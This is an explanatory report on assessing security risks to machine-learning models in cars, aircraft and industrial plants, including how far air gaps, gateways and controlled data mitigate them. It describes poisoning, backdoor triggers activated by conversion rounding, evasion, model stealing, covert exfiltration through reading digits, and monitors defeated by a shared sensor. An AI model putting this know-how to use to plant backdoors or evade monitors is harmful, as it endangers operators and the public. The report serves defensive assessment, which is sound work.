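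Breier and Hou found the same instability in four attacks on vehicle electronics. They rated each attack for different attackers, including an owner with unlimited access and a thief who has to remove and replace a part unnoticed. They also compared the first person to carry out an attack with a later attacker who has the published method. Three attacks changed rating depending on the attacker, and one, which uses electromagnetic pulses to disrupt a chip, received all four possible ratings. If its impact were major, its risk would range from 1 to 4.

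The jump from 4 to 17 points comes partly from the scale. HEAVENS, another automotive method, scores its factors in equal steps from 0 to 3, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023).

The standard's other two methods are simpler and worse for isolated systems. One looks only at the route: a network attack is high, an attack from an adjacent network medium, a local one low and a physical one very low. The other multiplies four numbers from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scheme for software flaws. For a physical attack, the highest possible result is

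8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.91.

Any score up to 1.05 counts as very low, so both methods automatically give every physical attack the lowest rating, whatever its details. But physical access is often what isolation leaves an attacker. An assessor using either method could therefore wrongly take the rating as evidence that an isolated system was safe from the contractor with the vibration sensor.

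Neither method has an obvious category for a sticker, because it touches the sign but not the car. The risk is 2 if the assessor classifies the sticker as physical and 4 if as adjacent.

Critics in the car industry have similar complaints. Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who report inconsistent results and very different interpretations of the window of opportunity. They also cite Schröder and Breier, who studied machine-learning models in automated driving and concluded that a single value cannot express the attacker's effort. Nobody can check the scores against experience because so few attacks on these models have been recorded. The expert weights that Bitton and colleagues collected have the same problem.

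One improvement is to separate the effort of inventing an attack from the effort of repeating it, as smart-card assessors do. For a mass-produced car, the effort of repeating the attack should usually decide the rating. When Breier and Hou rate a hardware step, they also don't count a product's specific resistance until the required evidence exists, and this rule is sensible for models too. If the plausible scores cover more than one risk value, the assessor should report the range and plan for the highest value when the consequence is severe or catastrophic.

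### Counting the same thing twice

An assessor who gives model stealing the severity of a crash that a later evasion attack could cause, and then rates the evasion attack too, counts the same crash twice. It is better to rate theft for the damage it does by itself and treat it as a step that makes evasion more feasible. A backdoor should also have a single row in the assessment, covering both the poisoned data and the trigger.

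An assessor can also count the same protection twice, which is more dangerous because it makes the risk look smaller. For example, they might rate the window of opportunity as difficult because a plant has an air gap, then lower the risk again by counting the air gap as a mitigation. Under AMC 20-42, the estimate of the threat already takes existing protection into account, so only new measures should reduce it further.

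The ISO/SAE 21434 categories can overlap too. A car that won't start is an operational loss for its driver, and the towing bill is a financial one. Separate ratings can show both, but adding them together would exaggerate the damage.

### How design changes the severity

A protective measure reduces an attack's severity if it limits the harm no matter what the model outputs. If the attacker can get past the measure with extra work, the possible harm is unchanged, and the assessor should count the measure under feasibility instead.

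An output limit can reduce severity. If the sign reader can slow the car but never raise its speed above what the driver has set, misreading 30 as 80 no longer makes the car speed up. The limit doesn't help when the reader misses a stop sign. In a plant, a limit on each step may not be enough. A model that can move a valve by only 2% at a time can still open it fully in 50 steps, so the valve also needs a limit on its position.

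A redundant sensor of another kind usually makes an attack less feasible. A sticker that hides a stop sign from the camera doesn't remove the sign from a stored map, so the attacker would have to tamper with both. A second camera of the same type adds much less protection.

An attack's rating also depends on how much control the model has. MIL-STD-882E defines five levels of software control: no safety impact, influential, redundant fault-tolerant, semi-autonomous and autonomous. A designer can reduce the severity of every attack on a model by moving the model from autonomous to influential, where it only gives advice. EASA limits what the model may do from the start. Developers of aircraft systems give each component an assurance level based on how serious its failure could be, and EASA will initially accept machine-learning parts only if they contain nothing at the two highest levels, A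 and B.

Under CISA's voluntary guidance of December 2025, plant owners should make sure any process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control. They should decide in advance when to switch back, for example when the model's outputs fall below a performance or safety threshold. They should also add the model's new failure states to their safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the model. The vendor contract should let the operator switch AI features off.

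CISA also recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. When a model changes the control logic, CISA suggests safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or state changes that give a person a chance to intervene.

Human confirmation works only if the person has time and an independent source of information. An operator who confirms an alarm by looking at the same reading on another screen has verified almost nothing. CISA recommends training staff to check the model against their own senses, separate vibration or temperature sensors, and voltage readings. It also warns that people who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand, so a manual fallback needs regular practice.

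False alarms weaken human confirmation further, and CISA tells owners to compare their rate with that of true alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 readings come from real faults, and the model detects nine of them but also gives a false alarm on 1% of the other readings, or about 100. Then 9 of 109 alarms, or 8%, are real. Operators will learn to dismiss alarms, and an attacker can speed this up by causing more false ones before hiding a real fault.

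### When does a monitor share the model's weakness?

A monitor shares the model's weakness if one action by the attacker can defeat both. The most obvious case is a shared sensor, as with the contractor's rubber washer. Sharing training data, a pre-trained model, a database of readings or a maintenance technician can have the same effect, although software diagrams won't show the technician.

EASA tells applicants who duplicate a function to check that the supposedly independent parts have uncorrelated errors. This check is necessary, but doing it on ordinary data isn't sufficient against an attacker. Two models may make different mistakes in fog and rain and still both fail on the same printed pattern. Testers need to design an attack on one model and try it on the other, then design an attack on both together.

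A lockstep chip runs the same instructions on two processor cores and compares the results, which catches a random fault in one core. Breier and Hou cite research showing that lockstep chips certified to the highest automotive safety level are still susceptible to deliberately injected faults.

For the landing system, a monitor that checks the brightness of the camera image could miss false runway markings, because the image would be clear. EASA proposes comparing the system's outputs with satellite positions and the airport's radio landing signals to decide which data to record. The same comparison during the approach would make a better monitor, since paint on the ground affects neither source. The comparison would be weaker if the landing system also used the satellite position to calculate its outputs.

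### The same outage in four machines

Suppose an attack on availability stops a model from answering for 10 seconds.

| System | Effect of the outage | Likely severity |
|---|---|---|
| Generator failure forecast, 30 days ahead | The forecast arrives 10 seconds late | Negligible |
| Landing guidance displayed to a pilot in daylight | The pilot looks out of the window, or breaks off the landing | Usually minor |
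| Car steering itself at 108 km/h, with no fallback | The car travels 300 metres without steering | Severe |
| Aircraft that needs constant correction to stay stable, with no backup | The crew loses control | Catastrophic |

If an outage lasts longer than the machine can safely run without the model, a fallback has to take over within that safe period. If the car hands control to a driver who needs 5 seconds to react, it travels 150 metres before the driver responds, so the designer may need an automatic system that keeps the car in its lane until then.

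An attacker can also trigger a safe fallback on purpose. A chemical plant that shuts down whenever its model stops responding may injure no one, but three shutdowns a week would severely disrupt operations. Managers might then disable the automatic shutdown, which could make the next model outage dangerous.

Even losing the generator forecast is harmless only if someone notices that it has stopped. If the screen still shows last month's "no fault expected", the outage has the same effect as a missed fault, and a worn bearing can run until it breaks.

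## What does isolation block, and what still gets in or out?

Isolation affects the feasibility part of a risk rating, and how much it should count depends on which routes into and out of the system remain. A model with no network connection still takes in readings, runs on hardware that someone else built, and produces warnings for people to act on.

### Channels in and out

| Channel | What can get in | What can get out |
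|---|---|---|
| Sensors | True readings, false readings, backdoor triggers | Usually nothing |
| Training data gathered earlier | Poisoned records, already reflected in the parameters | Plant readings, if the owner sent them to a vendor for training |
| Pre-trained components | Inherited backdoors, malicious code | Nothing directly |
| Software and model updates | Patches, new parameters, malicious code | Fault logs, if the vendor wants them in return |
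| Removable media | Any file | Any file |
| Maintenance laptops | Settings, programs, malware picked up elsewhere | Copies of the model, readings and logs |
| Staff | Commands, labels, changed settings | Whatever they remember, write down or photograph |
| Outputs people can see | Nothing | Warnings, probabilities and visible physical effects |
| Hardware | Parts that someone altered before delivery | The stored model, if someone steals a unit or sends it for repair; electromagnetic emissions |

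Disconnecting a system does not remove a backdoor already in the model's parameters, such as one created by poisoned records that a data supplier delivered two years earlier. To activate it, the attacker needs no network, only someone who can present the trigger to a sensor.

A maintenance laptop is riskier than a USB drive because it runs its own programs and may have been on a hotel network the night before. The plant has no air gap while an engineer has the laptop plugged into a controller with its Wi-Fi on.

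Physical effects are also outputs. A person outside the fence who hears a pump start or sees a vehicle brake may learn how the model responded to an altered input, even if no data leaves the system.

### Which way the gateway points

An outward-only gateway protects integrity, because nobody outside the plant can use it to change a reading, a parameter or a command. It does not protect confidentiality, because anything a computer inside sends to the gateway leaves the plant.

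An inward gateway protects confidentiality because nothing leaks back, but it can let in a poisoned record or an infected file along with the genuine ones. An attacker on the sending side can deliver an altered input but can't see the response.

A plant that publishes both its model's inputs and its outputs through an outward gateway may be revealing the model itself. If the model is a logistic regression, an attacker can solve for its weights without having chosen the inputs. For a model with 12 inputs, this takes only 13 published records, provided they differ enough and the probabilities are exact.

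Records from a steadily running machine hardly differ from one another, which gives some protection. In the earlier two-input fault model, with a vibration weight of 2 and a bias of −3, raising vibration from 0 to 0.01 moves the probability from 0.0474 to 0.0483, a change that rounding to two decimal places hides. The attacker would have to wait for a start-up or shutdown, when readings vary more. The owner can avoid most of this risk by publishing only the readings or only the probabilities.

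Malware inside the plant can also use an outward gateway to send stolen data. For data going to business networks, CISA recommends one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, where data is held so that staff can check it before it leaves. A check would probably catch a parameter file, but data hidden in the readings is harder to spot. If a plant publishes 500 readings a second and malware replaces the last decimal digit of each, it can send about 200 bytes a second. At four bytes per parameter, sending the 2,225-parameter network that Tramèr and colleagues copied would take under a minute, and sending a model with 50 million parameters would take about 11 days. Removing the last digit of each reading in the buffer would destroy the hidden data.

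Few plants can operate with data moving in only one direction. A plant whose gateway only lets data out still needs new versions of the model, and someone usually brings them in on a drive. If the plant adds an inward gateway for updates, the two gateways form a loop. An outsider could then send a query through the inward gateway and read the answer from the outward one, unless staff check what passes through at least one of them.

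### The four attacks at each degree of isolation

The gateway in this table points outwards, as CISA prefers for plants.

| Attack | Segmented network | One-way gateway | Air gap | Stand-alone device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Closes direct writing from the internet; leaves permitted connections and suppliers | Closes all writing from outside networks; leaves suppliers, updates carried in, and sensors if the model retrains | Closes and leaves the same routes as the gateway | Also closes writing from other plant machines; leaves suppliers, the service port, and sensors if the model retrains |
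| Evasion | Closes inputs sent directly from the internet; leaves sensors and permitted connections | Closes all inputs sent from outside networks; leaves sensors and malware carried in | Also closes remote viewing of the outputs; leaves sensors and malware carried in | Also closes false readings from other plant machines; leaves the sensor and the service port |
| Model inversion | Closes public queries; leaves queries from permitted machines | Closes chosen queries from outside; leaves published outputs | Closes remote access to outputs; leaves insiders and copies held by the vendor | Also closes queries from other plant machines; leaves queries on a captured unit |
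| Model stealing | Closes public queries; leaves a break-in to the file store | Closes chosen queries from outside; leaves published data and files that malware sends out | Closes remote querying and copying; leaves drives, backups and the vendor's copy | Also closes copying from other plant machines; leaves the unit itself |

Isolation protects most against outsiders who attack by sending queries. An air gap prevents remote querying, which stops most query-based model stealing and model inversion. Evasion through sensors remains possible however isolated the model is, because it has to sense something to be useful. Isolation also doesn't prevent poisoning that happens before the model is installed.

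Replacing an outward gateway with an air gap blocks no additional routes for poisoning. For evasion, it only stops outsiders from watching how the model responds. An owner who cares more about physical harm than secrecy therefore gains little from the change and loses an easy way to send out monitoring data. Segmentation is much weaker than either, because an intruder who takes over a permitted machine can use its connection in both directions.

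The stand-alone device is the best protected against intruders on the plant's network, but it can be the most vulnerable to theft because the whole system fits in one box that a thief can carry off and examine. A camera unit by a public road is far more exposed than one bolted inside a locked turbine hall.

Removable media can restore some of the access that an air gap takes away. Suppose someone carries a drive in and out of the plant once a month. At one query per trip, an attacker would need more than three years to send the 41 queries that copied an average logistic regression model. Malware on the drive could send all 41 from inside the plant in less than a second and bring the answers out on the next trip. Malware that found the parameter file could copy it without querying the model.

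### Breaches on record

The best-known breach of an isolated network was carried out by Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. It exploited a Windows flaw that let malicious code run as soon as someone opened a folder containing a doctored shortcut file. Stuxnet also collected information about the engineering projects it found, according to the news site SecurityWeek. It was probably not the first malware to target air-gapped systems, since researchers have dated a sample of the spying tool USBStealer to 2005.

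The security company ESET later compared 17 malware toolkits built to reach air-gapped networks. According to Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*, USB drives were the only observed way in, and every toolkit had espionage as a purpose. More than 75% used malicious shortcuts or autorun files, which Windows can run automatically when someone plugs in a drive. ESET's news site, WeLiveSecurity (2021), adds that ESET found no actual or suspected use of covert physical transmission, such as through sound or light. An assessor with limited time should therefore check the USB ports before looking for such leaks.

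These 17 are only the toolkits that somebody found. All of them targeted Windows, which may partly reflect where security companies install their software. An infected controller that doesn't run Windows could easily go unnoticed by them.

More recent cases follow the same pattern. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) reports that the group targeted air-gapped systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019. Between May 2022 and March 2024, it used another set of tools capable of reaching air-gapped systems against a government organisation in an EU country.

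*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and links to North Korea. The first victim opens a malicious shortcut on an ordinary connected computer. When someone plugs a USB drive into that computer, malware copies itself onto the drive, disguised as a shortcut. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*, when someone opens that shortcut on an isolated machine, a second program collects data and hides it on the drive to be carried back out. The drive can also bring in new commands, so it works as a slow two-way connection. The magazine's account names no victims, so it is better evidence of what the tools can do than of how much damage they did.

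Nearly all of this was spying, so there is a much longer record of attacks on the confidentiality of isolated plants than on their safety. But malware that can copy files can often change them too, and Stuxnet both copied and changed files.

### How often do drives carry malware?

Honeywell's *2025 Cyber Threat Report* (2025) gives figures from stations where staff at industrial sites must scan their drives before bringing them in. From October 2024 to March 2025, the stations scanned 31.4 million files and blocked 4,984, or about one in 6,300. If infected files were spread evenly, a drive with 500 files would have roughly an 8% chance of carrying one. The true figure is probably lower because one infected drive often contains several infected files.

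The blocked files also include harmless ones. Honeywell's list of the most common detections includes 109 of EICAR, a test file that engineers use to check whether a scanner works. Honeywell attributes 37% of blocked files to a worm called Ramnit, but its list counts 699 Ramnit detections, which would be 14%. Honeywell sells the scanning stations, so it benefits if the threat looks large.

Honeywell's *Cybersecurity in 2024* reports that 51% of malware was designed for USB devices, up from 9% in its 2019 report. It also reports that 82% of malware could disrupt industrial operations by taking away operators' view or control. The 82% figure doesn't measure how often such disruptions happened.

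Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the company's software blocked threats from removable media on 0.24% of industrial computers that quarter, and threats from the internet on 7.61%. The share for removable media has fallen from 0.33% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q4 2025* (2026). Most of the worms and viruses found on drives were variants of threats from around 2010 or programs that use the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency.

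The 30-fold difference between the internet and drives doesn't apply to an isolated plant, where the internet route should not exist. The statistics also come from Windows computers that share data with Kaspersky's cloud network, so they probably include few air-gapped machines. Old malware can still do harm in an isolated plant. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT, worms can open network ports, change settings and make software fail long after their controlling servers have shut down. A model that has to respond within milliseconds could miss its deadline because of a cryptocurrency miner that wasn't aimed at the plant.

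The internet figure may matter more to an assessor. A blocked internet threat means the computer had access to outside services at that moment, and the sample includes control servers and engineers' workstations. Some of their owners may believe these machines are isolated. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that misconfiguration had left live connections in test environments they had assumed were isolated. An assessor should ask for both the network diagram and a test of the isolation, such as an attempt to reach an outside address from every machine.

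### Malicious code in model files

Pickle, a common format for saving Python objects, shows how a deserialisation attack works. A Pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding the object. When a computer loads the file, it runs those instructions, including any that an attacker has added.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in early 2024. Others that exploited the same weakness were still turning up in early 2025, despite new protective measures. These counts don't measure how likely a given download is to be malicious. They also cover only a public site, and many plants get their models from a vendor, who may have started from a public model.

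An air gap stops the malicious code from contacting its author, but the code can still run. It could delete warnings or alter readings on the generator's server before they reach the model, without any instructions from outside.

Updating Keras, a widely used library for building models, does not fully protect against malicious model files. Keras lets developers put custom Python functions inside a model, and versions after 2.12 have a safe mode that guards against malicious ones. But Smith and Ingram explain that Keras still loads files from older versions with the old, vulnerable code, so an attacker can supply a file in the older format.

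Attackers can also get in through the libraries themselves. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package to Python's public package index under the same name as a component of PyTorch, another popular library. The installer gave priority to the public index, so some developers got the attackers' version, which collected user names and files and sent them out. A plant behind an air gap would not have leaked its files this way, but its vendor's developers work on connected computers, and their software ends up in the plant.

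A model can also change when it is converted to run on the controller. Small devices often need less precise parameters, such as 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals. Smith and Ingram cite studies in which the conversion itself activated a hidden behaviour. This could happen through rounding. Suppose a toy model reports a fault when 1.4 × vibration + 1.4 × temperature exceeds 4. With both readings at 1.5, the score is 4.2 and the model reports a fault. If the conversion rounds both weights to 1, the score falls to 3 and the model no longer reports it. Real conversions round much more finely, but an attacker who trains the model can arrange for thousands of small rounding errors to shift the result in the same direction. Acceptance tests should therefore use the converted model on the actual device.

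Smith and Ingram recommend checksums or digital signatures, tools that scan model files, loading modes that don't run code, and testing in a separate environment. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It can't reliably reveal tampering if it arrives on the same drive as the file, because an attacker could replace both. A digital signature works better offline, since the plant can store the vendor's public key in advance and check each delivery against it. Neither would help if the vendor signed a file that was already malicious.

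### What isolation costs

Isolated systems get security patches late. One of the ESET researchers, quoted in Dark Reading, said that many of the 17 toolkits exploited flaws that already had a patch. Honeywell recorded 31 detections of files that exploit the 2010 shortcut flaw, more than 14 years after Microsoft fixed it. The scanning stations stopped those files, so the detections don't prove that any plant was still vulnerable, but old exploits clearly keep circulating as long as old machines are in use.

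More frequent updates shorten the wait for patches but require more deliveries. If a plant installs updates every six months, a new patch waits three months on average, compared with about two weeks if it updates monthly. Suppose each delivery has a 1% chance of bringing in malware, independently of the others. The chance of malware getting in this way during a year is about 2% with two deliveries and 11% with twelve. Honeywell lists patch distribution among the systems that attackers target, so an owner has reason to check updates at least as carefully as other files.

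When owners can't patch a machine promptly, Honeywell suggests stopping files on drives from running automatically, disabling unused ports and, where feasible, allowing only approved programs to run. A list of approved programs suits an isolated machine better than a virus scanner because the list doesn't go out of date when new malware appears. Of the 1,826 distinct threats that Honeywell's stations found, 124 were not in its earlier reports.

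Isolation also makes outside monitoring harder. CISA tells owners to log the model's inputs and outputs, record who accesses it, and track the data that leaves. An air-gapped plant can keep all these logs, but an outside security team or the vendor sees them only when someone carries them out, so an intrusion may come to light months later. An outward gateway can send logs out continuously, which is the best argument for choosing one over an air gap. But anyone who can read the receiving network can then learn from the logs too.

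Drift can also go unnoticed if the vendor was the only one checking for it. The vibration alarm, for example, has a threshold of 106, and normal readings have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2. If an overhaul made the generator run more smoothly, the mean might fall to 97. A worn bearing that used to raise vibration from 100 to 109 would then raise it from 97 to 106, which doesn't exceed the threshold. The operators might well be pleased with the change, because false alarms would fall from about one in 740 normal readings to one in 300,000.

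Staff can detect this drift without a connection. CISA suggests statistical process control, in which staff plot a value over time and investigate when it leaves its usual range. The average of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so a drop from 100 to 97 would be obvious on the first day. But someone at the plant has to be responsible for the chart and know that a quieter machine may need a new threshold.

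Inconvenience can also undermine isolation. The most frequent incident in Honeywell's separate network-monitoring service was someone plugging in a USB device, with 84 cases in six months. Devices that depend on the vendor's cloud may give people more reason to break isolation. CISA warns that if a vendor isn't open about its product, the owner may not know which functions make outside connections. An owner who wants to keep an air gap should find this out before buying, because a technician trying to fix a broken device can otherwise use a mobile phone to bridge the gap in a minute.

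## When do regulators and assessors accept isolation or controlled data as mitigation?

An assessor can reasonably accept an air gap as mitigation for the attack routes it closes, provided the owner shows that it closes them. Few regulators state this as a rule. Most ask for a list of risks, a measure against each, and evidence that the measures work, and leave the applicant to argue that isolation is one of those measures.

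### EASA's security objectives

EASA's concept paper on machine learning sets three objectives for information security. Under IS-01, the applicant identifies the security risks that could affect safety for each AI-based system and its datasets, including threats specific to machine learning. Under IS-02, the applicant documents how it will mitigate those machine-learning threats. Under IS-03, it verifies that these measures reduce the risks to the level that the certification rules for each type of aircraft define as acceptable.

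If the landing system that finds the runway in a camera image has a frozen model and no network connection, the applicant might list four risks under IS-01, namely poisoned training images, false markings near the runway, queries by someone who has bought a unit, and inputs sent over a network. Isolation is a measure against the last. To satisfy IS-03, the applicant would have to show that the unit has no connection at any time, including during maintenance, and that evidence would not count towards the other three risks.

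This is an inference, because none of the three objectives mentions isolation. But it fits the way EASA wants applicants to verify their measures, which is by a combination of analysis, security-oriented robustness testing and reviews, chosen to suit the threat. (Its example for poisoning is STRIP, which has the limits described earlier.)

EASA's demand that systems fail safely even under unforeseen attacks also limits how much an applicant can rely on any one measure. A safety argument that no longer holds once someone crosses the air gap would not meet that demand.

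EASA describes a separate layer called safety risk mitigation, such as a monitor that hands over to a traditional backup when the model's output looks wrong. An applicant may use this layer to compensate for incomplete explainability or incomplete evidence about how the model learned, but not for unmet security objectives. For example, adding a backup does not excuse an applicant from showing who had access to the training images, although the aircraft may well need the backup anyway.

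### The organisation behind the aircraft

Provision ORG-02 in the same concept paper applies to the company rather than the product. The company should continuously assess security risks during design, production and operation. EASA suggests that the assessment cover tampering with training, validation and test data, as well as inputs that could stop the model from responding. Such inputs include those in the wrong format and "sponge examples", which are used in energy-latency attacks.

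Isolating the aircraft does not protect the design office, where engineers may download datasets and software libraries onto connected computers. An applicant who responds to ORG-02 with only a diagram of the aircraft's network has therefore addressed only one of the three phases.

EASA wrote ORG-02 to prepare companies for two EU regulations on information security, together known as Part-IS. According to EASA, one has applied since 16 October 2025 and the other since 22 February 2026. The concept paper is only guidance, but EASA expects companies to manage risks such as data poisoning during development as part of complying with Part-IS.

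### Adjusting the objectives to the risk

Where a product has security assurance levels, how strictly EASA applies an objective depends on the level. The applicant may have to meet the objective with independence (someone other than the developer checks the work), meet it without independence, or negotiate with the authority how far to meet it. An isolated system probably has the best chance of some relief through negotiation, but EASA does not list the absence of a network connection as a separate reason to apply an objective less strictly.

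EASA is stricter about development assurance, which is how carefully a company builds and checks a component. Aircraft designers can sometimes lower the assurance level for one component because another would catch its failure. For now, EASA doesn't allow this inside a machine-learning constituent, because it has little experience with the technology. An applicant therefore can't use strong protection around the model to justify developing it less carefully.

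EASA states in the concept paper's foreword that the paper is not definitive guidance. It can still affect a project, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document used to settle that project's certification questions.

EASA has also proposed more formal rules in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and is partly a response to the EU AI Act. The specifications would cover the aviation domains identified in Article 108 of the Act, and EASA hopes to extend them to others later. An NPA is a consultation draft, so its specifications are not binding until EASA adopts them. An applicant should agree with EASA at the start of a project which text to follow, because certification can take years and the rules may change in that time.

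### What the AI Act requires, and from when

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Security measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and, where appropriate, must address the five groups of attack described earlier.

Isolation is surely a relevant circumstance. The provider of a stand-alone device could reasonably argue that the device needs no limit on internet queries. But the same article also covers tampering with training data and pre-trained components, which can happen before the device is built, so isolation can't be the only mitigation.

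The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits isolated systems badly because many of their remaining attackers are insiders. The contractor who services the generator's vibration sensor has permission to handle it, but not to put a rubber washer under it, which would hide a worn bearing. A provider might argue that the contractor is not a third party, but it would be unwise to rely on this because the safety risk is the same regardless of his legal status.

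The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Civil aircraft mostly come under EASA's own rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

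The supporting standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft, so it gives an assessor little help. Once the EU has published a reference to a finished harmonised standard, authorities assume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirement unless there is evidence otherwise (a "presumption of conformity"). Until then, following the draft shows that the provider has thought about the problem, but it has no special legal weight.

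### Keeping the AI system out of the plant

For infrastructure, the joint guidance CISA published in December 2025 is more specific about network design, but it is voluntary. It recommends push-based designs, which give the AI system no persistent access to the plant's network.

In a pull design, the AI server logs in to the plant's database whenever it needs readings, so anyone who takes over the server gets that login. In a push design, a computer in the plant sends the readings out on its own schedule, and the AI server has no account inside the plant. CISA also recommends brokered designs, in which the plant writes readings to a third server and the AI system collects them there, so neither needs to connect to the other.

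The generator forecast would suit a push design. Every hour, a plant server could send average vibration, temperature and load to a computer on the business network, where the model predicts failures up to 30 days ahead. A maintenance planner reads the forecast and decides whether to send someone. An attacker who takes over the model could hide a worn bearing or report one that doesn't exist, but could not use the model's computer to stop the generator or change its settings. The delay of up to an hour hardly matters for a 30-day forecast. Sending averages instead of raw readings also reveals less about the plant, and is consistent with CISA's preference for "features or summaries".

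A push design can still let data into the plant, because many network protocols require the receiver to send back acknowledgements. If the sending software has a flaw, an attacker who controls the receiver might exploit it through those replies. A one-way gateway prevents this, but a firewall rule that only blocks incoming connections does not. An assessor should find out which one the plant has before accepting "push-based" as a description.

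A design that is push-based for readings can still bring new parameters into the plant if a vendor retrains the generator model on the exported readings and the plant installs it on a controller. In this case, CISA tells owners to treat the AI system like any other new equipment. They should test its effects on safety, approve any new connection, such as remote access, and route that connection through the buffer network or controlled access computers that the plant already uses.

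CISA also recommends keeping the training data within the organisation's control. Owners should know where the data is stored, who can view or change it, and how vendors use it, especially if they do so from the cloud or from abroad. The guidance doesn't define "control" precisely, so a vendor's cloud might qualify if the contract fixes where the data stays, how it is transferred and who may change it. But a contract gives weaker protection than a locked server room, and CISA warns that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government even against the customer's interests.

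### Zero trust assumes that the boundary has failed

Zero trust is an approach to security in which no user or device gets access just because it is already inside the network. The defender assumes that an intruder is inside too, and tries to limit what they can do. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA published in April with the Department of War and three other departments and agencies, advises owners against buying components or systems that "assume security through air-gapping or segmented architecture alone". The reasons are familiar from past breaches, in which people bridged air gaps, set up network zones incorrectly or allowed more traffic than they meant to.

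The National Security Agency (NSA) followed with its own guidance on 8 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*. The guidance is mainly for owners of national security systems, the Department of War and defence suppliers. The NSA's announcement gave no deadline for implementing it. ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA sees the growing use of AI in operational technology as a source of new risks and attack surfaces.

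CISA objects to relying on isolation alone, so its position is compatible with the December 2025 guidance, which relies on a boundary between the AI system and the plant. CISA calls segmentation one of the most effective controls in operational technology and wants each zone to be able to run without outside networks. An owner can install a one-way gateway and also restrict accounts, monitor traffic and separate the safety systems behind it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre led international partners in writing similar principles. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Agencies Release New Guidance to Secure Industrial Networks*, the agencies ask owners to reduce exposure and to design security into connections from the start.

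The main practical objection to zero trust is that old equipment may not support it. A controller installed 20 years ago may be unable to check a user's identity or keep a log. Strict access checks could also lock out an operator in an emergency. CISA's guidance says emergency access should remain possible under documented procedures, and it names network segmentation as a compensating control where the usual zero-trust measures would be impractical or disruptive. This is about as close as the guidance comes to explicitly accepting isolation. An assessor has a better reason to accept isolation for an old controller that can't support authentication than for a new device whose vendor left authentication out to save money.

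Zero trust also misses some threats to machine-learning systems. According to MeriTalk, it requires continuous verification of users, devices, workflows and communications. A vibration sensor with a washer under it would pass all of these checks, and so would a backdoor in the model's parameters. Zero trust can stop an intruder from moving from an office computer to the model's server, but it does not verify that a reading is true or that the training data was sound.

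### Nuclear, medical and defence rules

US nuclear regulation credits isolation more explicitly than the aviation and infrastructure texts above. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes an acceptable network design with five security levels. Data may flow only outwards from the two most protected levels, and equipment at a lower level may not initiate communication with equipment at a higher one. Plant operators can use the guide to show that they meet a binding rule on protecting digital systems.

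Even there, one-way flow is only part of the protection, because the guide combines it with controls on portable devices, staff and suppliers. The guide also applies to digital equipment in general. A gateway that satisfies it would keep outside traffic away from a fault classifier but would not show that the classifier's fault records were correctly labelled.

Keeping a medical device offline does not necessarily exempt it from security duties in the United States. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to "cyber devices", which must be able to connect to the internet. The Food and Drug Administration interprets this broadly in its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025), and counts devices with a USB, Ethernet or serial port that could provide a connection. An infusion pump with such a port may therefore still be a cyber device even if the hospital never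 connects it. Whether a device could connect is a sensible test for assessors in other sectors too.

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a military assessor has to use other requirements. The US Department of Defense (DoD) issued zero-trust guidance for operational technology in November 2025, according to Federal News Network's *Five stages to secure military operational technology using zero trust* (2026). DoD says that its general cybersecurity instructions and its security requirements guide for control systems are authoritative, and that the zero-trust outcomes help owners adapt and strengthen their security objectives. The owner of a closed military network therefore still has to address each requirement.

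### What makes a data source controlled?

Owners often offer controlled data as a mitigation for poisoning, much as they offer an air gap for remote attacks. A data source is controlled if its owner restricts and records where the data comes from, how people handle it and who changes it. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance led by the NSA, recommends tracking where data comes from, checking its integrity with cryptographic hashes, signing trusted revisions and restricting access. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage how they collect data and where it comes from.

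| Control | What it can stop or reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded origin | Records from an unknown or unapproved source | False records from an approved source |
| Restricted write access | Changes by people who have no need to make them | Changes by people who keep their access |
| Hashes and signatures | Changes made after signing | Anything that was already false |
| Independent label checks | Widespread mislabelling | A few wrong labels; poison with correct labels |
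| Protected collection | Tampering with sensors and their surroundings | Places that nobody can guard, such as public roads |

A useful record of origin includes the sensor, its last calibration, the time of measurement and every later change to the data. The NSA's guidance suggests keeping these records in a signed, append-only ledger. If an attack is discovered, the owner can then find all the data contributed by a particular sensor or technician and retrain the model without it.

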